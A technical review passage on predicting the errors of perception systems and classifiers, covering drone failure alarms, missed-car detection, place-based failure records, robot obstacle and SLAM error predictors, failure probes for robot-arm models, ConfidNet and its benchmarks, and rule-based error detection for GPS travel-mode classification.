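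It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the timing of the alarms. Flying straight ahead gives visual odometry the least information about depth, because nearby objects shift little between frames, and moving sideways gives it more. Sidesteps might therefore help even at random times. A control would be a drone that makes the same number of manoeuvres at random times. The closest comparison is a chart in Daftry's thesis that includes flights using the confidence score. Introspection did better than the confidence score at both tree densities, but the thesis doesn't report how many manoeuvres each method triggered.

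The number of alarms matters because a drone that stops often will rarely need rescuing. Saxena carried the drone through the forest by hand for about 20 km and recorded 825 alarms, or one every 24 m. Saxena then trained a model to choose among four recovery manoeuvres. In flight, 66% of alarms ended in recovery with this model, compared with 43% with random choice, but the network that raised the alarms also determined whether the drone had recovered.

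If the drone did not recover, it landed on the spot, which Saxena did not count as an intervention. The learned manoeuvres failed 56 times in at most about 6 km of flight, or at least one landing every 110 m or so on average. A figure of 1,200 m between interventions therefore doesn't mean 1,200 m of uninterrupted flight. The 2016 paper doesn't mention such landings, but it also omits the number of alarms and false alarms.

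### Guessing what set off the alarms

The predictor outputs only a score, without a reason. Daftry and colleagues went through frames that had triggered alarms on one test flight and suggested explanations for three groups of them: over-exposure, strong rotation between frames, and open ground. The first two fit known weaknesses of the depth program. But the team had no stereo measurements during these flights, so they could not check whether the depth maps were wrong when the alarms went off.

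The open-ground alarms are the hardest to interpret. Daftry and colleagues describe open ground as a previously unseen scenario that the model flagged as uncertain. But the model learned from errors on familiar scenes, and nothing in that training makes its score rise for unfamiliar ones. Open ground may be difficult for visual odometry, since distant objects shift little between frames. Or the alarms may have been false, since there were no trees to hit.

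## Robots and cars that collect their own error labels

The drone team avoided labelling video by hand because a stereo camera could check the single-camera depth maps. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* describes two general ways for a robot to label its own errors. It can compare the base system with a better reference, which may be an expensive sensor or a program too slow to run on the robot, since the comparison can happen after the drive. Or it can compare the base system's estimates over time, because later data often show that an earlier estimate was wrong.

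Automatic labels also make it easier to retrain the error predictor whenever the base system changes. But these methods label an output as an error whenever it disagrees with the reference. They therefore miss mistakes that the base system and the reference share, and they mark correct outputs as errors when only the reference is wrong.

### Cars that vanish from one picture

In *Failing to Learn*, a team at the University of Michigan looked for cars that an object detector had missed. An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises and gives the box a confidence score. The team ignored boxes with no car in them, partly because test drivers notice when a car brakes for nothing.

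Two checks find cars the detector may have missed. The first tracks each detected car from frame to frame and flags places where the tracker still puts a car but the detector has no matching box. The second uses the left and right images of a stereo pair. It estimates how far each part of the scene shifts between them, moves the boxes from the right image by that amount, and flags any that have no matching box in the left image.

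Many of these suspicions are wrong. The tracker may follow one car twice, the estimated shift may be far off for a small car, or the detector may have drawn a false box in only one image. The team therefore trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to pick out the real misses. The forest sees no pixels, only 11 numbers:

- the suspected box's position (two numbers), width, height and confidence
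- how many of the detector's boxes overlap it, with their median overlap and median confidence
- the same three numbers for other tracked or shifted boxes that overlap it

The tracking version adds the length of the track.

A disagreement marks only a possible miss, so training the forest still requires true labels. The team took them from a video game, whose engine tracks the position of every car. It recorded 80,655 stereo pairs in 104 sequences, trained the forest on 12 sequences and tested it on the other 92. It then applied the same forest, without retraining, to KITTI, a set of real street recordings. The table gives the average precision for three detectors, from weakest to strongest. If the system flags every disagreement, this figure is the share of disagreements that are real misses.

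| Detector | Check | Game, flag everything | Game, forest | KITTI, flag everything | KITTI, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Tracking | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| SSD | Stereo | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | Tracking | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Faster R-CNN | Stereo | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | Tracking | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| RRC | Stereo | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

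The forest helps least with the strongest detector, whose disagreements are already mostly real misses. Scores are higher on KITTI, probably because the images are easier. Its evaluation excludes many of the small and half-hidden cars that the game data include.

These scores cover only suspected misses, so a car that the detector never finds, in either image or in any earlier frame, doesn't lower them. In another test, the team added the flagged boxes to RRC's output on KITTI, and the F1 score for finding cars rose from 84.0% to 87.5%. If nearly all the boxes were right, the share of cars missed fell from about 28% to 22%, so the method recovered only about a fifth of the missed cars. Tracking flagged 1,335 misses and stereo flagged 1,509, but only 493 were flagged by both.

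A human driver can also serve as the reference. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, recorded how far a driving model's output differed from the driver's actions and trained a second model to predict the difference. These labels can't distinguish a dangerous choice from one that differs from the driver's but is just as safe.

### Remembering where the detector failed

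The Michigan team also mapped its suspected misses in Oxford and found that some intersections had about twice the error rate of others that looked similar. In *Learn from experience* (2017), Gurău, Rao and colleagues used such patterns to make predictions. They drove the same route in Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months, about 60 km in all, and recorded how well a pedestrian detector did at each place. For reference they used a second pedestrian detector that works on laser scans, which the car needs only to build the record.

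Before the car has any observations of a place, it treats every detector success rate θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely there. A correct detection is a success, and a missed pedestrian or a false detection is a failure. After *k* successes in *n* observations, θ follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*. The car treats the detector as failing at that place if θ is below a threshold, such as 0.6.

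Suppose two of three observations at a junction were successes. The probability that θ is below 0.6 is then 0.48. If the penalty is 1 point both for driving autonomously with a failing detector and for handing over needlessly, the expected penalty is 0.48 for driving and 0.52 for handing over, so the car drives itself. If the penalty for driving with a failing detector is 3 points instead, the expected penalty for driving rises to 1.43 and the car hands over.

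Gurău and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which past observations to use. One uses everything recorded near the place, so it can mark difficult stretches before the trip begins. The other uses only earlier images that match the current view, which keeps a night drive from relying on daytime results. When both methods let the car drive itself for the same share of the route, matching by appearance led to slightly fewer mistakes.

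The gain in safety was modest. The older of the two pedestrian detectors made at least one mistake in about 43% of all frames, according to the laser comparison. With appearance matching, a threshold of 0.6 and equal penalties, the car drove itself on 41% of frames, and 30% of those contained a mistake. Tripling the penalty for driving with a failing detector cut autonomous driving to 24% of frames, and 26% of those still contained a mistake.

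The decisions also changed too often for a person to follow. In one setting, the car went only 1 m on average before switching between autonomous and human driving. Gurău and colleagues cite research which found that a driver can need up to 15 seconds to take over.

Some of the recorded mistakes are made by the laser rather than the camera detector. In a check against 3,627 hand-labelled pedestrians, the laser-based scores mostly agreed with the true ones, but some images on which the camera detector did well got low scores. The newer detector, which was state of the art on two pedestrian benchmarks, appeared to make mistakes on more frames than the older one. Gurău and colleagues suspect that it found pedestrians the laser had missed. With such labels, the car would underestimate the camera detector's reliability in places where the laser fails.

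### Which part of the image caused the error

*IVOA* marks small parts of the image that are likely to cause errors in a robot's obstacle detector. By contrast, the drone's score covered a whole frame, and a place record doesn't help on a new route. The detector uses a stereo camera to decide whether the ground ahead is clear. During training, the robot also carries a Kinect, an infrared depth sensor. The trained predictor can then run on other robots without one.

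The paper's abstract describes comparing plans made from vision with plans made from the depth sensor, but its labelling procedure compares points on the ground one by one. For each point on a grid in front of the robot, both systems judge whether the area within 10 cm is clear. The procedure then finds the point in the left camera's image, cuts out the patch around it, and gives the patch one of four labels:

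| | Kinect: clear | Kinect: obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Stereo: clear** | Correctly clear | Missed obstacle |
| **Stereo: obstacle** | False obstacle | Correct obstacle |

A drive of just over 1.4 km produced about 6 million patches this way. The error predictor is a neural network that learned to predict the label from a patch of 100 × 100 pixels. To estimate how reliable each prediction is, the method runs the patch through the network 20 times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Letting the error predictor abstain on the 30% of patches with the most variation raised its average accuracy over the four labels from roughly 90% to just over 96%.

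The same method worked for a second stereo program after retraining. Both programs mistook a reflection on floor tiles for an obstacle, but only the first missed a plain wall. Each program's predictor anticipated these results correctly. Grouping the first program's predicted errors revealed two main causes, reflections and the dark strips at the foot of walls.

The Kinect limits which errors the method can learn. Sunlight interferes with its infrared camera, so the outdoor training data come only from times with little sun. The predictor therefore had no labels from bright sunlight, where glare and hard shadows are common.

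### Using the predictions to map and plan

Rabiee and Biswas, who also built IVOA, applied the idea in *IV-SLAM* (2020) to a robot that maps its surroundings while tracking its own position. The base system picks out distinctive points in each image, matches them with points in its map, and works out where the camera is. Each point's error label is the distance between its position in the image and the position predicted from the map. The method spreads these errors over the surrounding parts of the image, and a network learns to predict the resulting error values from the image alone.

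The base system then takes fewer points from unreliable areas and gives those points less weight. On more than 7 km of campus recordings, split between training and testing, this raised the average distance between tracking failures from 357 m to 621 m. On KITTI, where the original system had no tracking failures, the average position error stayed at 0.77%. The network had learned to rate the robot's own shadow, reflections, lens flare and pedestrians as unreliable.

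If the estimated camera position is wrong, the distances no longer show which points were bad. Rabiee and Biswas therefore use a laser-based position estimate to find and exclude these frames. As a result, the training data lack labels from the frames where tracking was worst.

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) uses error predictions to choose routes. Navigation failures are too rare to train a large network on directly, so one network first learns from plentiful depth-camera labels which image patches are likely to produce depth errors. A second stage takes only those patches as input and learns which ones lead to navigation failures. A person signals when the robot fails, and every suspect patch within a fixed time before the signal gets the failure label, though some may have had nothing to do with the failure.

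After each trip along a section of the map, the planner updates its estimate of the chance of failing there. The researchers compared it with a planner that only counts past failures on each section. Like a place record, the counting planner can't identify a dangerous section until something has gone wrong there. On a real building floor, the robot completed all 20 tasks with the first planner and 16 with the counting planner. In simulation, the figures were 97 and 83 out of 100.

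They also trained a single network to predict navigation failures straight from whole images. It did about as well as the two-stage version in the training environment but much worse in a new one. In the new environment, the two-stage version recognised a little over 70% of failures, and mostly missed those whose causes looked very different from the training examples.

### Failure probes for robot arms

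*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an error predictor for a vision-language-action model. This kind of model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. The predictor is a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activations. At each step it estimates whether the attempt will fail and which of ten kinds of failure is likely, such as a bad grasp, the wrong object or no progress. The labels used to train the probe came from another AI model.

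Google's Gemini model used video of each failed attempt to classify the failure and mark when it began, at a cost of about one cent per failure. The probe trains only on the steps up to that point, so that it learns to recognise signs of a coming failure rather than its results, such as an object already on the floor. On one of the simulated benchmarks, three other ways of labelling the steps lowered early detection by 24% to 50% on average.

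The early-detection score in the table below is the share of failures flagged in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect probe would score 100, and one that flagged attempts at random as they began would score 20. The last two columns give the percentage of failures of each kind that the probe classified correctly, averaged over the kinds. The researchers merged rare kinds, so guessing would score 14% in simulation and 20% on the real robot.

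| What is new in the unseen tasks | Early detection, seen tasks | Early detection, unseen tasks | Kind of failure, seen tasks | Kind of failure, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task (simulation) | 68 | 40 | 34 | 26 |
| Combination of familiar elements (simulation) | 67 | 47 | 36 | 23 |
| Skill (simulation) | 68 | 39 | 34 | 20 |
| Task (real robot) | 48 | 26 | 54 | 22 |

On unseen real-robot tasks, the probe was only slightly better than chance at both jobs. The three kinds it ranked most likely included the right one 70% of the time, while three kinds picked at random from the five would include it 60% of the time.

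Alarm thresholds also transferred poorly. A standard method, set to allow false alarms on at most 20% of successful attempts, averaged 19% on seen tasks and 37% on unseen ones. Podolinsky and colleagues used a stricter method that also required the probe to catch at least 35% of failures in time. It found an acceptable threshold in only 7 of 14 runs, and false alarms on unseen tasks stayed within the target in 5 of those 7.

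Gemini's timing of failures also affects how the probe compares with other methods. On unseen real-robot tasks, the probe scored less than one point higher than SAFE, an earlier probe. When the researchers moved every failure time one second later, SAFE scored higher. In the simulated tests with new tasks, combinations and skills, the ranking didn't change.

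## Learning from the classifier's own training data: ConfidNet and its tests

A robot can gather new error labels as it drives, but the only labelled data available for an image classifier is often its training set, on which it makes few mistakes. ConfidNet, an error predictor from 2019, partly addresses this problem by learning a more detailed target than whether the classifier was right or wrong. It predicted errors better than the classifier's own confidence did in its designers' tests, but this advantage did not hold across datasets in a larger comparison.

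### Too few mistakes

Suppose a classifier is trained on 50,000 labelled images and gets 99.8% of them right by the end of training. It makes only 100 mistakes on the whole training set. If it is right on 80% of new images, it will make about 100 mistakes on every 500 of them.

The 100 training mistakes are also likely to be unusual. A large network can memorise most hard pictures, so the ones it still gets wrong tend to be extreme cases, such as mislabelled pictures. The new images it gets wrong are more often ordinary ones near the border between two classes. An error predictor trained on the training mistakes may therefore learn little about mistakes on new images.

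One remedy is cross-fitting. The team splits the images into ten parts and trains ten classifiers, each on nine of the parts, then tests each classifier on the part it didn't see. At 80% accuracy this produces about 10,000 mistakes, and the final classifier can still be trained on every image. But the mistakes come from the ten classifiers rather than the final one, which can classify borderline images differently, and those are the images where an error predictor is most needed. Internal features also differ from one network to the next, so a predictor that uses them as input can't simply pool the ten sets of results.

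Alternatively, the team can hold back 5,000 images. At 80% accuracy, the classifier whose errors they want to predict will get about 1,000 of these wrong, but it will have a tenth less training data.

### Predicting the probability of the true class

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) kept the training images but changed the target. They trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. Suppose a classifier given a picture of a cat outputs 0.60 for dog, 0.35 for cat and 0.05 for fox. Its confidence is 0.60, but the true class probability is 0.35. If the animal were a dog, both numbers would be 0.60.

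For a picture *x* with true class *y*, write this probability as *P*(*y* | *x*). ConfidNet outputs an estimate *ĉ*(*x*) between 0 and 1, and training minimises the average squared error over *N* pictures:

(1/*N*) Σ (*ĉ*(*xᵢ*) − *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*))².

If the target, the probability of the true class, is above 1/2, the classifier's answer is right because no other class can have a higher probability. If the target is below 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes, the answer is wrong because the largest of *K* probabilities that sum to 1 is at least 1/*K*.

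Between those values, the classifier may be right or wrong. With ten classes, if the true class has a probability of 0.4, the classifier is right when the next most likely class has 0.3 and wrong when another class has 0.45. The uncertain range runs from 0.1 to 0.5 for ten classes and from 0.001 to 0.5 for a thousand. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between right and wrong answers in that range on CIFAR-10. They suggest overconfidence as the reason, since a network that is confidently wrong leaves little probability for the true class. The guarantees apply to the true class probability, not to ConfidNet's estimate of it, and the true value is unknown for a new picture.

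This target makes every training picture informative. Right answers with confidence 0.55 and 0.99 have the same error label but different true class probabilities. However, whenever the classifier is right, the true class probability equals the classifier's confidence. In the example with 50,000 images, the classifier is right on 49,900, so ConfidNet mostly learns to reproduce a number that the classifier already outputs. It can learn where that number is misleading only from the 100 mistakes, so the richer target only partly makes up for the shortage of errors.

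### How ConfidNet trains and what it gained

The team first trains the classifier as usual and freezes it. It then trains ConfidNet, a stack of five small layers that takes as input the features just before the classifier's final layer. Finally, the team copies the part of the classifier that extracts features and trains the copy together with ConfidNet at a lower learning rate. The original stays frozen, so its predictions don't change. On CIFAR-100, this last stage raised average error precision from 72.7% to 73.7%. It roughly doubles the computation, because each image passes through two feature extractors.

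A longer paper by Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, repeated the tests over five training runs. The table gives the results in per cent. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. The column for held-out images shows results for a version of ConfidNet trained on a tenth of the data, which the classifier had not seen.

| Dataset and classifier | Average error precision: confidence | ConfidNet, training images | ConfidNet, held-out images | AUROC: confidence | AUROC: ConfidNet, training images |
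|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 47.3 | 59.7 | 38.2 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| MNIST, small image network | 36.1 | 45.5 | 31.9 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| SVHN, small image network | 46.2 | 48.6 | 43.2 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 48.4 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 91.2 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100, larger network | 71.3 | 73.6 | 73.8 | 85.9 | 87.2 |

ConfidNet trained on the classifier's own training images beat confidence on every dataset, by 2 to 12 points of average error precision and about 1 point or less of AUROC. The original paper reported only one run per dataset and showed a gain of almost 20 points for the first classifier in the table, so the benefit can look larger in a single run than it is.

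ConfidNet also had higher average error precision than two more elaborate scores. The Trust Score compares a picture's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier many times with random units switched off and averages the outputs. On CIFAR-100, though, Monte Carlo dropout had a better (lower) area under the risk–coverage curve, 0.101 against ConfidNet's 0.108.

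Part of the gain came from training a second model, whatever its target. In the single-run tests on CIFAR-10, confidence alone had an average error precision of 45.4%. ConfidNet reached 48.0% when trained on error labels and 49.9% when trained to predict the true class probability, so error labels account for more than half of the improvement. On SVHN the figures were 48.2%, 50.0% and 50.7%, and the 0.7-point difference between the two training targets is smaller than ConfidNet's usual variation between runs.

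Corbière and colleagues also tried dividing the true class probability by the classifier's confidence. This ratio is closer to an error label because it is 1 for every right answer and less than 1 for every wrong one. It did worse than the undivided probability on CIFAR-10, at 48.8%. It did better on CamVid, a set of street scenes in which the classifier labels every pixel, with 51.4% compared with 50.5% for the undivided probability. CamVid has far more errors because each pixel counts as an example, so this result fits the idea that the undivided probability is most useful when errors are scarce.

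### Held-out data, reweighting and artificial failures

The held-out column in the table shows that ConfidNet can do badly when it has few mistakes to learn from. On both MNIST classifiers and on SVHN, ConfidNet trained on held-out images did worse than plain confidence. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a held-out tenth is 6,000, and classifiers with accuracy above 97% make fewer than 180 mistakes on them.

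CIFAR-100 allows a fairer comparison between the two kinds of mistakes. The classifier was right on 95.56% of its 45,000 training images and 65.96% of the 5,000 held-out ones, which leaves about 2,000 training mistakes and 1,700 held-out ones. The two versions of ConfidNet did almost equally well, so the number of mistakes seems to have mattered more here than whether they came from fresh images. That might not be true of a classifier with 99.8% training accuracy, whose remaining mistakes would be much more unusual.

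A simpler idea is to give the rare mistakes more weight during training. Corbière and colleagues tested focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples that the model already predicts well. On CIFAR-10 it reached 47.8%, slightly below ordinary training on error labels. A loss that directly rewards ranking right answers above wrong ones reached 44.0%, below plain confidence. Extra weight adds no information about mistakes that aren't in the data.

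Artificial failures could add such information. Liu and colleagues made them for their networks that recognise actions from several sources, such as video frames and maps of motion. During training, their method swaps a block of 32 to 256 internal features between two sources, which resembles a case where the sources contradict each other. It also shifts part of the training label from the true action to an extra "outlier" class, in proportion to the number of features swapped. If it swaps 128, the label is half the true action and half the outlier class. Small swaps therefore create examples close to real data, on which the network learns to be somewhat less sure. In use, the system ignores the outlier class and takes the largest probability among the real classes as its confidence.

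The training also adds a penalty whenever the combined network is less confident than a network that uses a single source. Such a drop in confidence is a sign of error, and was between 22 and 52 percentage points more common among wrong answers than right ones, depending on the dataset. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty nonetheless discourages one source from being confidently wrong, because lowering the single-source network's confidence also avoids it.

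Compared with the best earlier method, the two additions together raised AUROC by up to 1.63%, and the share of errors accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of right answers fell by up to 15.45%. The additions also made the classifier more accurate. Unlike ConfidNet, this method retrains the base classifier to make its ordinary confidence more useful, so a team that can't change its classifier can't use it.

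Training on pictures from unrelated datasets helps networks recognise unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't work as well for predicting errors. According to Liu and colleagues, it lowers confidence on ordinary pictures too, which brings the confidence scores for right and wrong answers closer together.

### ConfidNet in a wider comparison

Jaeger and colleagues scored each classifier together with its confidence measure, using the area under the risk–coverage curve, because retraining a classifier changes its mistakes. Besides ConfidNet, they tested Deep Gamblers, which gives the classifier an extra output for declining to answer, and a method by DeVries and Taylor that trains a classifier to produce a confidence score alongside its answer. The three methods have similar goals, but nobody had compared them before.

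The benchmark uses six image datasets, and its corrupted images cover 15 kinds of damage at five strengths. The table shows some of the results for ordinary image networks. Scores are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. The averaged version of confidence uses Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per image.

| Test images | Plain confidence | Averaged confidence | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 |
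| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 |
| Everyday objects in broad groups | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 |
| Everyday objects, unseen subtypes | 175 | 173 | 176 |
| Tumour tissue | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 |
| Tumour tissue, other hospitals | 143 | 151 | 132 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 |

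ConfidNet beat plain confidence on tissue images and CIFAR-10, and trailed it narrowly on everyday objects and CIFAR-100. On wildlife images it did much worse, with an AUROC of 70.8 against 89.1 for plain confidence. The classifiers in the wildlife test had nearly the same accuracy, so the gap came from ConfidNet's ranking. Deep Gamblers' own score and the method of DeVries and Taylor also did much worse than plain confidence on wildlife.

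The conclusion that no published method beat the softmax baseline therefore mostly means that none beat it consistently. It also depends partly on counting averaged confidence as a form of the baseline. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet beat plain confidence and lost only to the averaged version, which runs the classifier 50 times on each picture.

On CIFAR-100, the better method depends on whether the classifier is already trained. For each method, the researchers used validation images to choose whether to train the classifier with dropout. They chose dropout for ConfidNet and no dropout for plain confidence, and the resulting classifiers had accuracies of 73.3% and 75.1%. ConfidNet ranked its classifier's answers better, with an AUROC of 88.9 against 87.4, but its system still had a worse risk–coverage result because the classifier made more mistakes. These results favor plain confidence for someone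 building a new system, but ConfidNet for someone adding an error predictor to a finished classifier, since AUROC matters more in that case.

The baseline, plain confidence, did well except mainly on entirely new classes. When a CIFAR-100 classifier saw pictures from a different set of everyday photographs, ConfidNet scored 285 and plain confidence 321, where lower is better. The largest raw score before softmax did better than both, at 270. But methods that suit new classes tend to do badly elsewhere. On a large pretrained network, a measure of distance from the training data scored 219 against confidence's 238 when the new classes came from CIFAR-10, but 158 against 70 on unseen subtypes of known classes.

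The benchmark tested ConfidNet only on fairly small image networks, not on the large pretrained one. Where results in the table are close, the ranking could also change under the measure that Traub and colleagues proposed, which gives less weight to a few very confident mistakes. The gap on wildlife is probably too large to depend on the choice of measure, especially since it also appears in the AUROC.

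### Signals that repeat what confidence already says

Shin and Kim examined why internal features, such as those ConfidNet uses, often add so little to confidence. They built many error scores from the features of one large network, varying which part of the features to use, how to measure distance, and whether to compare an image with all training images or only those of its predicted class. Comparing within the predicted class mattered most, raising AUROC by 5.6 points when they used a score alone but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence.

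This is probably because the classifier has already used the same evidence. If a picture's features lie between those of cats and dogs, the picture is far from the typical cat, and softmax splits the probability between the two classes, so the distance score and the confidence score both flag it. A distance score can therefore look useful when tested alone but add little to the confidence score.

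The combined score that Shin and Kim built from this finding also avoids most of the shortage of errors. It learns what normal features look like from training pictures that the classifier got right, so it has plenty of examples. After removing the 512 main directions of variation, which mostly separate the classes, it takes the distance to the 100th nearest training picture of the predicted class. It converts this distance and the classifier's confidence into percentiles, *s*ᵣ and *s*ₘ, where higher means more likely to be right, and combines them:

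*S* = *w* ln *s*ₘ + (1 − *w*) ln *s*ᵣ.

The method needs examples of mistakes only to choose *w*, a single number. The best value was 0.95 for the networks whose confidence already ranked answers well and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence ranked them worst. On average across images with distribution shift, the combination raised AUROC from 83.2 to 84.1 for EfficientNet-B4 and from 85.3 to 85.8 for ConvNeXt-B, a stronger network.

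Most scores in the comparison did worse than confidence when used alone. On one network, the distance to the nearest training pictures in the full feature space had an AUROC of 49.4, which is no better than chance. None of the 19 alternatives was a trained error predictor like ConfidNet, so the test doesn't show whether a second network could extract more information from the same features.

Shin and Kim present their method as a way to catch silent, confident failures, but the AUROC gains are averages over all errors and don't show how many of the most confident errors the method catches. It can't catch a picture whose features look entirely typical of the wrong class, because neither the confidence nor the distance indicates an error.

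A small test from November 2026 shows that adding a redundant signal can even make error prediction worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one classifier on CIFAR-10 and set aside several groups of 1,000 images for building and checking error scores. The classifier was right on 92.92% of test images. Its confidence had an AUROC of 92.30, and adding entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities spread over the classes, raised it to 92.35. Adding the distance from the average features of the predicted class lowered it to 88.14. The distance alone scored 82.24.

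The logistic regression that combined the signals could have ignored the distance by giving it a weight of zero, but it was trained on 1,000 images with only 76 classifier mistakes. It was also trained to produce accurate probabilities rather than a good ranking, which Gogulapati suggests may matter. The distance measure was also crude, since it treats each class as a single cluster and ignores links between features. With one dataset and one training run, the result is a reason to combine signals carefully, but not evidence against distance scores in general.

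In the same test, choosing a threshold also required held-out images. Gogulapati wanted a statistical guarantee that at most 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. Because the calculation accounted for 315 candidate rules, even a rule that accepted no wrong answers in the calibration set had to accept at least 171 images to qualify. With 250 calibration images, neither the distance score nor the combination of all three signals produced a rule that met the target.

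With 1,000 calibration images, a qualifying rule based on entropy alone accepted 84.82% of test images, and 2.05% of those were wrong. The three-signal combination accepted 80.61%, and 2.21% of those were wrong. A designer with few labelled images may therefore gain more by using them to set a confidence threshold than to train a second predictor.

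## Error detection rules for GPS trajectories

In *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023) studied a classifier that predicts a person's mode of travel from GPS points. For each mode, they learned a readable rule for detecting the classifier's errors. A rule might flag the answer "bus" if the trip was faster than any bus trip in the training data. The rule therefore gives a reason for the flag, while ConfidNet and the drone's failure score output only a number. The rules detected errors with an F1 of up to 0.984, but when the team also used rules to replace the flagged answers, accuracy in the main test rose by at most 1.3 percentage points.

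### Vehicles missing from the training data

The base classifier uses the time-stamped positions of a trip to label it as walk, bike, bus, drive or train. Xi and colleagues built it for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, as part of a programme that models normal human movement. The agency wanted to use it in places where people also travel in ways missing from the training data, such as auto-rickshaws in South Asia, paid scooters in some cities and boats in Venice. The classifier gets every such trip wrong because none of its five labels fits, so the team needed a way to tell when not to trust it.

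Xi and colleagues considered introspective prediction but objected that it only predicts failure and doesn't try to explain or correct it. That is true of the drone's failure score, whose designers had to guess why it had raised an alarm, but less true of *Failing to Learn*, where the boxes flagged as missed cars could be added directly to the detector's output. Xi and colleagues also ruled out methods that check a classifier's answers against known logical requirements. Nobody had written such requirements for this task, so they had to derive their rules from data.

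### One rule per class

An error detection rule for class *i* has the form

error(*x*) ← predᵢ(*x*) ∧ (cond₁(*x*) ∨ cond₂(*x*) ∨ …).

Here *x* is a trip, and predᵢ(*x*) is true if the classifier assigns the trip to class *i*. The arrow means "if", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The rule flags an answer of class *i* when at least one of the listed conditions holds, and the system changes that answer to "unknown".

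Xi and colleagues used two kinds of conditions. For one kind, they trained a separate neural network for each class to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a trip is a drive. The condition is true when the network outputs "yes". If the base classifier outputs "bus" and the drive network outputs "yes", at least one of them is wrong.

The other kind of rule sets a speed limit for each class, based on the highest speed among that class's training trips. On a scale where the fastest car trip has a speed of 1, the fastest train trip reached 0.751. A trip at 0.8 is faster than every train, bus, bike and walking trip in the training data, so any prediction other than "drive" is suspect. One faulty GPS reading in the training data could raise the limit for a class.

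The rules are readable, but a condition that depends on a neural network is as opaque as the network. A broken speed limit gives a physical reason to distrust the classifier's answer, while a "yes" from the drive network shows only that another network gave a conflicting answer, not why.

### How a rule changes precision and recall

The precision of the class "bus" is the share of "bus" answers that are right, and its recall is the share of actual bus trips that the classifier labels "bus". Error precision and error recall measure how well a rule finds mistakes. Withholding "bus" answers can raise the class's precision but not its recall.

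Two properties of the rule determine both changes. Its support, *s*, is the share of "bus" answers on which it fires. Its rule confidence, *c*, is the share of those firings that are real errors. Xi and colleagues worked out the effects by counting examples. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, restated them as conditional probabilities:

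- *s* = Pr(a condition holds | the answer is "bus")
- *c* = Pr(the answer is wrong | the answer is "bus" and a condition holds)
- *P* = Pr(the trip is a bus trip | the answer is "bus"), the precision
- *R* = Pr(the answer is "bus" | the trip is a bus trip), the recall

The rule withholds a share *s* of the "bus" answers, and a share *s*(1 − *c*) of all "bus" answers is both right and withheld. The precision of the remaining answers is therefore (*P* − *s*(1 − *c*)) / (1 − *s*). Subtracting the original precision gives

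change in precision = *s*/(1 − *s*) × (*c* − (1 − *P*)).

Recall falls because the rule withholds some right answers:

fall in recall = (1 − *c*) × *s* × *R*/*P*.

The factor *R*/*P* is the number of "bus" answers divided by the number of actual bus trips. It converts a share of the answers into a share of the trips. Neither formula assumes that the conditions are independent of each other or of the classifier's errors.

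Suppose the classifier gives 1,000 "bus" answers, 800 of them right, and the data contain 1,000 actual bus trips. Precision and recall are both 0.80. A rule flags 150 of the answers, 120 of them errors, so its support is 0.15 and its confidence is 0.80. Discarding the flagged answers raises precision by (0.15/0.85) × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.106 and lowers recall by 0.20 × 0.15 × 1 = 0.03. Of the 850 remaining answers, 770 are right, as in the opening example of an error predictor, so precision is now 0.906 and recall is 0.77.

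Precision rises whenever the rule's confidence is greater than 1 − *P*, the class's original error rate. This threshold can be very low. If 98% of "bus" answers are right, a rule raises precision even when only 5% of the answers it flags are wrong and the other 95% are false alarms.

Shakarian and colleagues call a condition "error detecting" if the class's precision is no higher when the condition holds than it is overall. They prove that this is true exactly when withholding the flagged answers does not lower precision. Even a condition that holds at random meets the definition, because it leaves precision unchanged. To be useful, a condition also has to catch many errors without lowering recall much.

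The confidence a rule needs to be helpful changes with the data. If unfamiliar vehicles reduce the precision of "bus" from 0.80 to 0.50, a rule's confidence must exceed 0.50 instead of 0.20. Shakarian and colleagues expect some conditions to keep working across such changes, such as those that check whether a classifier has given the same object two contradictory labels.

### Choosing the conditions

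The designer sets a limit, ε, on how far the recall of each class may fall. The learner then looks for the set of conditions that raises precision most within that limit. Recall falls by the number of false alarms divided by the number of actual trips in the class, so the limit caps the number of false alarms. With 1,000 actual bus trips and ε = 0.03, the rule for "bus" may flag at most 30 correct bus predictions.

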